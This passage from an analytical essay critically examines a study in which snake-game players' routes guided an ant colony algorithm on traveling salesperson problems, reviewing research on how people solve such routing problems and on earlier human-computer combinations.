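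The results they then describe point at least partly the other way. Best and Simon recorded people's mouse movements and clicks and found that most moves went to the nearest unvisited point. The nearest-point rule alone made worse tours than people did. When Best and Simon combined it with a plan for the tour's overall shape, their simulation came quite close to human performance. On this account, a player's overview would matter for only a minority of the links.

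Best later looked at the timing more closely and found that people scanned the problem for two or three seconds before starting, then made many exploratory mouse movements around their first couple of moves. After that, their movements became short and direct. He concluded that the solution doesn't simply "pop out" of the display. People do seem to form a rough overview, but they have to look around to get it.

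He also blurred everything except the area around the mouse pointer, expecting people to do worse. They did slightly better, with an excess of 2.7 percent instead of 4.1 percent on 20 points, though the difference was not statistically significant. A vague impression of the whole and a sharp view of nearby points seem to be enough.

Another proposal, from MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, is that people start with the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points, and then add the interior points wherever the detour is smallest. The shortest tour always visits the points on the hull in their order around it. *Some Tours are More Equal than Others* (Tak, Plaisier and van Rooij, 2008) compared tours from a programmed version of this procedure with human ones and found that their shapes differed substantially and systematically on five of six sets of points.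 Two tours can have nearly the same length but share few links, so a model that predicts lengths well may still be wrong about what people do.

The closest evidence for the Gestalt idea comes from Ormerod and Chronicle (1999), in *Global perceptual processing in problem solving*. In the first of four experiments, they found a linear relationship between how good a figure people judged a tour to be and how close it was to optimal. But people may be able to recognize a good tour without being able to produce one, and the snake players saw only apples, with no finished tours to judge.

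### Do people plan by clusters?

The group's hypothesis gives clusters a central role. Marupudi, Harsch and colleagues tested this directly in *Use of clustering in human solutions of the traveling salesperson problem* (2022). They showed 40 layouts of 10 to 30 points to 67 students, who first drew a circle around each group of points they saw. After five minutes of unrelated arithmetic, the students saw the same layouts again, half of them flipped, and drew a tour through each.

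In 52 percent of cases, the tour finished each of the student's own clusters before moving to the next. Even on layouts with little cluster structure, the figure was 43 percent. Random tours almost never followed the clusters. Students also took at least 50 milliseconds longer to move between clusters than within them, after the researchers allowed for the longer distance.

Random tours are a weak baseline, though. Marupudi and colleagues also computed the shortest tours and found that these followed the students' clusters about as well as the students' own tours did, and even better on the less clustered layouts. A good tour drawn by any method will therefore tend to follow the clusters. The nearest-point rule will often do so too, since the nearest point usually belongs to the same cluster. The extra time between clusters is better evidence of planning, but a person might also hesitate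 there because no obvious next point is nearby.

Evidence from a different task also favors regional planning. In *Path planning and optimization in the traveling salesman problem*, Wiener, Ehbauer and Mallot (2006) found that people navigating between targets did better than the nearest-point rule, partly by planning region by region.

If people help the ants by exploiting clusters, they should help most where the clusters are clearest. Dry, Preiss and Wagemans (2012), in *Clustering, Randomness, and Regularity*, found that people draw better tours on highly clustered layouts than on random ones, and better on random than on very regular ones. Each level of the snake game had fewer distinct clusters than the one before, so the players' contribution should have shrunk.

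The published relative improvements shrink from level to level, but the one for level 3 doesn't fit the published averages. In standard deviations of the unassisted runs, the gain was about 1.0 on level 1, 0.5 on level 2 and 1.4 on level 3. Level 3 had the fewest clusters but the largest gain, so the data don't support the cluster explanation. The test is imperfect, though, because the game had only three layouts and clusters may also make a layout easier for the ants.

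### Can people tell good links from bad ones?

A person could also help by recognizing which parts of a route are already right. Acuña and Parada (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, studied this in a contest at the University of Santiago in Chile. Students drew tours through 28 sets of points. They could try as often as they liked, and after each attempt the program showed how much longer their tour was than the shortest possible one. The 28 students in the analysis drew 6,441 tours and practiced for an average of 2.6 hours.

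Acuña and Parada scored each change to a student's best tour by taking the share of kept links that belong to the optimal tour and subtracting the share of removed links that do. For example, if 12 of the 16 links a student keeps are in the optimal tour, and so is 1 of the 4 removed, the score is .75 minus .25, or .50. Random changes would average zero. The students scored significantly above zero, so they tended to leave the good parts alone and work on the bad ones. Their scores fell with repeated attempts at the same problem, which Acuña and Parada attribute to the students running out of ideas.

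These results are encouraging for interactive machine learning, especially for the 2016 tool, in which users chose which links to change. They are less relevant to the snake game, because a snake player goes through the apples once and can't take anything back. Acuña and Parada also analyzed only the 28 of 68 entrants who had come within 5 percent of the shortest tour on every problem. When Holzinger and colleagues cite the study, they mention the feedback and the unlimited attempts but not this selection.

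The students' tours improved significantly between their first and last attempts at a problem. Some students must also have played a level of the snake game more than once. If they improved in the same way there, their later hints should have been better than their first, which the group could check in its records.

### Could a simple rule supply the same hints?

The competing accounts differ on which of a player's links should help the ants. If an overview matters, the useful hints should be mainly those that a nearest-apple rule would miss, such as leaving a cluster on the side facing the next one. If people mostly go to the nearest apple, then most of their hints repeat information the ants already use, since the ants' own rule includes link length. The boost would then mainly strengthen the ants' preference for short links, and a programmer could get a similar effect by raising the exponent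 on distance.

The players' very long steps could reflect either human judgment or the nearest-point rule. A player with a plan makes a long step when moving to a distant cluster, but the rule also produces long steps because it tends to leave isolated points until the end.

If Holzinger's group recorded the players' routes, it could use them to test whether the gain comes from human judgment or from the simplest rule, going to the nearest remaining apple. It would divide each player's links into those that followed this rule and those that didn't, then boost only one kind at a time for fresh ants. If the links that didn't follow the rule produced most of the gain, players would be contributing something beyond it.

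Even that wouldn't show that the ant algorithm needs a person, because programs can draw routes about as well as people do. Best turned his account of human route drawing into a program that groups nearby points into clusters and plans an order for the clusters. It then looks ahead over at most six points and finds the shortest path through them to the one farthest along in the plan. It takes only the first step of that path before planning again. Its tours were about as good as people's, and its estimated solution times grew with the number of points at about the same rate as theirs. Sajedinia and colleagues tested another program that works from clusters down to single points. Its tours were 14.2 percent too long, while students' tours of the same maps averaged 12.6 percent too long.

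The better psychologists understand the player's overview, the easier it is to replace the player with a program. Programs already give the simulated ants other kinds of hints. In *DeepACO* (2023), Ye and colleagues trained a neural network on earlier cases to estimate how promising each link in a new case is, and the ants use these estimates when choosing links. The method beat ordinary ant algorithms on eight kinds of problem. Unlike a player, the network needs training cases, but for routing problems a computer can generate as many as needed.

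### Problems that nobody can see

Holzinger's medical examples involve patient records with many attributes, which nobody can look at the way a player looks at the apples in the game. Whether the result applies to such records depends on how much people's skill at routing relies on vision.

Sajedinia and colleagues tested this by coloring half the points red and half blue. For one group of students, a link between points of different colors counted as twice its length on the screen, and the average excess rose from 12.6 to 20.7 percent. A second group saw the same colors but could ignore them, and had an excess of 12.7 percent, so the colors themselves weren't distracting.

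The researchers conclude that people solve the ordinary problem with the visual system and need less efficient methods when the distances to be minimized no longer match those on screen. Doubling some distances also adds mental arithmetic, which could explain part of the increase. The students adapted to some extent. The researchers' program, which used only screen distances, had an excess of 34.5 percent on the same task.

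Kickmeier-Rust and Holzinger nevertheless want to apply their result to teaching games, where an algorithm would choose the order in which a student meets tasks and explanations. Such a game may have hundreds or thousands of elements, and the "distance" between two of them is time or effort. They say their study provides "some indications" that human intervention would help in such games. Even this cautious claim is generous, because a teacher may well know which lesson should follow another, but that knowledge has little to do with seeing clusters of apples.

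### Earlier attempts to combine people and route programs

In 2017, Holzinger and colleagues described their work as, to their knowledge, "the first attempt to introduce totally external guidance" to a running solver. In their main paper on the snake game, they also call the study the first of its kind, as far as they know. This may be true of ant algorithms, but not of route optimization in general.

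Michie, Fleming and Oldfield published *A comparison of heuristic, interactive and unaided methods of solving a shortest-route problem* in 1968. According to Best, people in their study did nearly as well as a specialized search program, and one person beat it. Krolak, Felts and Marble published *A man-machine approach toward solving the traveling salesman problem* in 1970. Holzinger's group cites Acuña and Parada, who cite the 1970 paper, so the group was one reference away from it. By 2000, a prototype for planning delivery routes had the computer make small improvements while the user picked promising regions and helped it out of dead ends. It was competitive with most earlier systems on standard test cases.

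A problem with a better-known game, Quantum Moves, is relevant to the snake experiment. In 2016, Sørensen and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its players, who moved a simulated atom to a target as quickly as possible, had found solutions where purely numerical optimization failed. Two years later, the physicist Dries Sels showed that a simple algorithm outperformed the players. Sørensen and colleagues retracted their paper in 2020. The players' solutions had looked special because they were compared with numerical methods that did worse. Nobody seems to have published a similar challenge to the snake experiment, or an independent replication of it.

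More general evidence also suggests that the strength of the algorithm matters. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI on their own, and to lose when the AI was better.

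By this standard, the snake game did well, because the assisted ants beat both the players and the unassisted ants, assuming the ants had equal time to search. If a leading route solver replaced the ants, the computer would be far ahead of the players from the start, and combinations of people and computers tended to lose in that situation.
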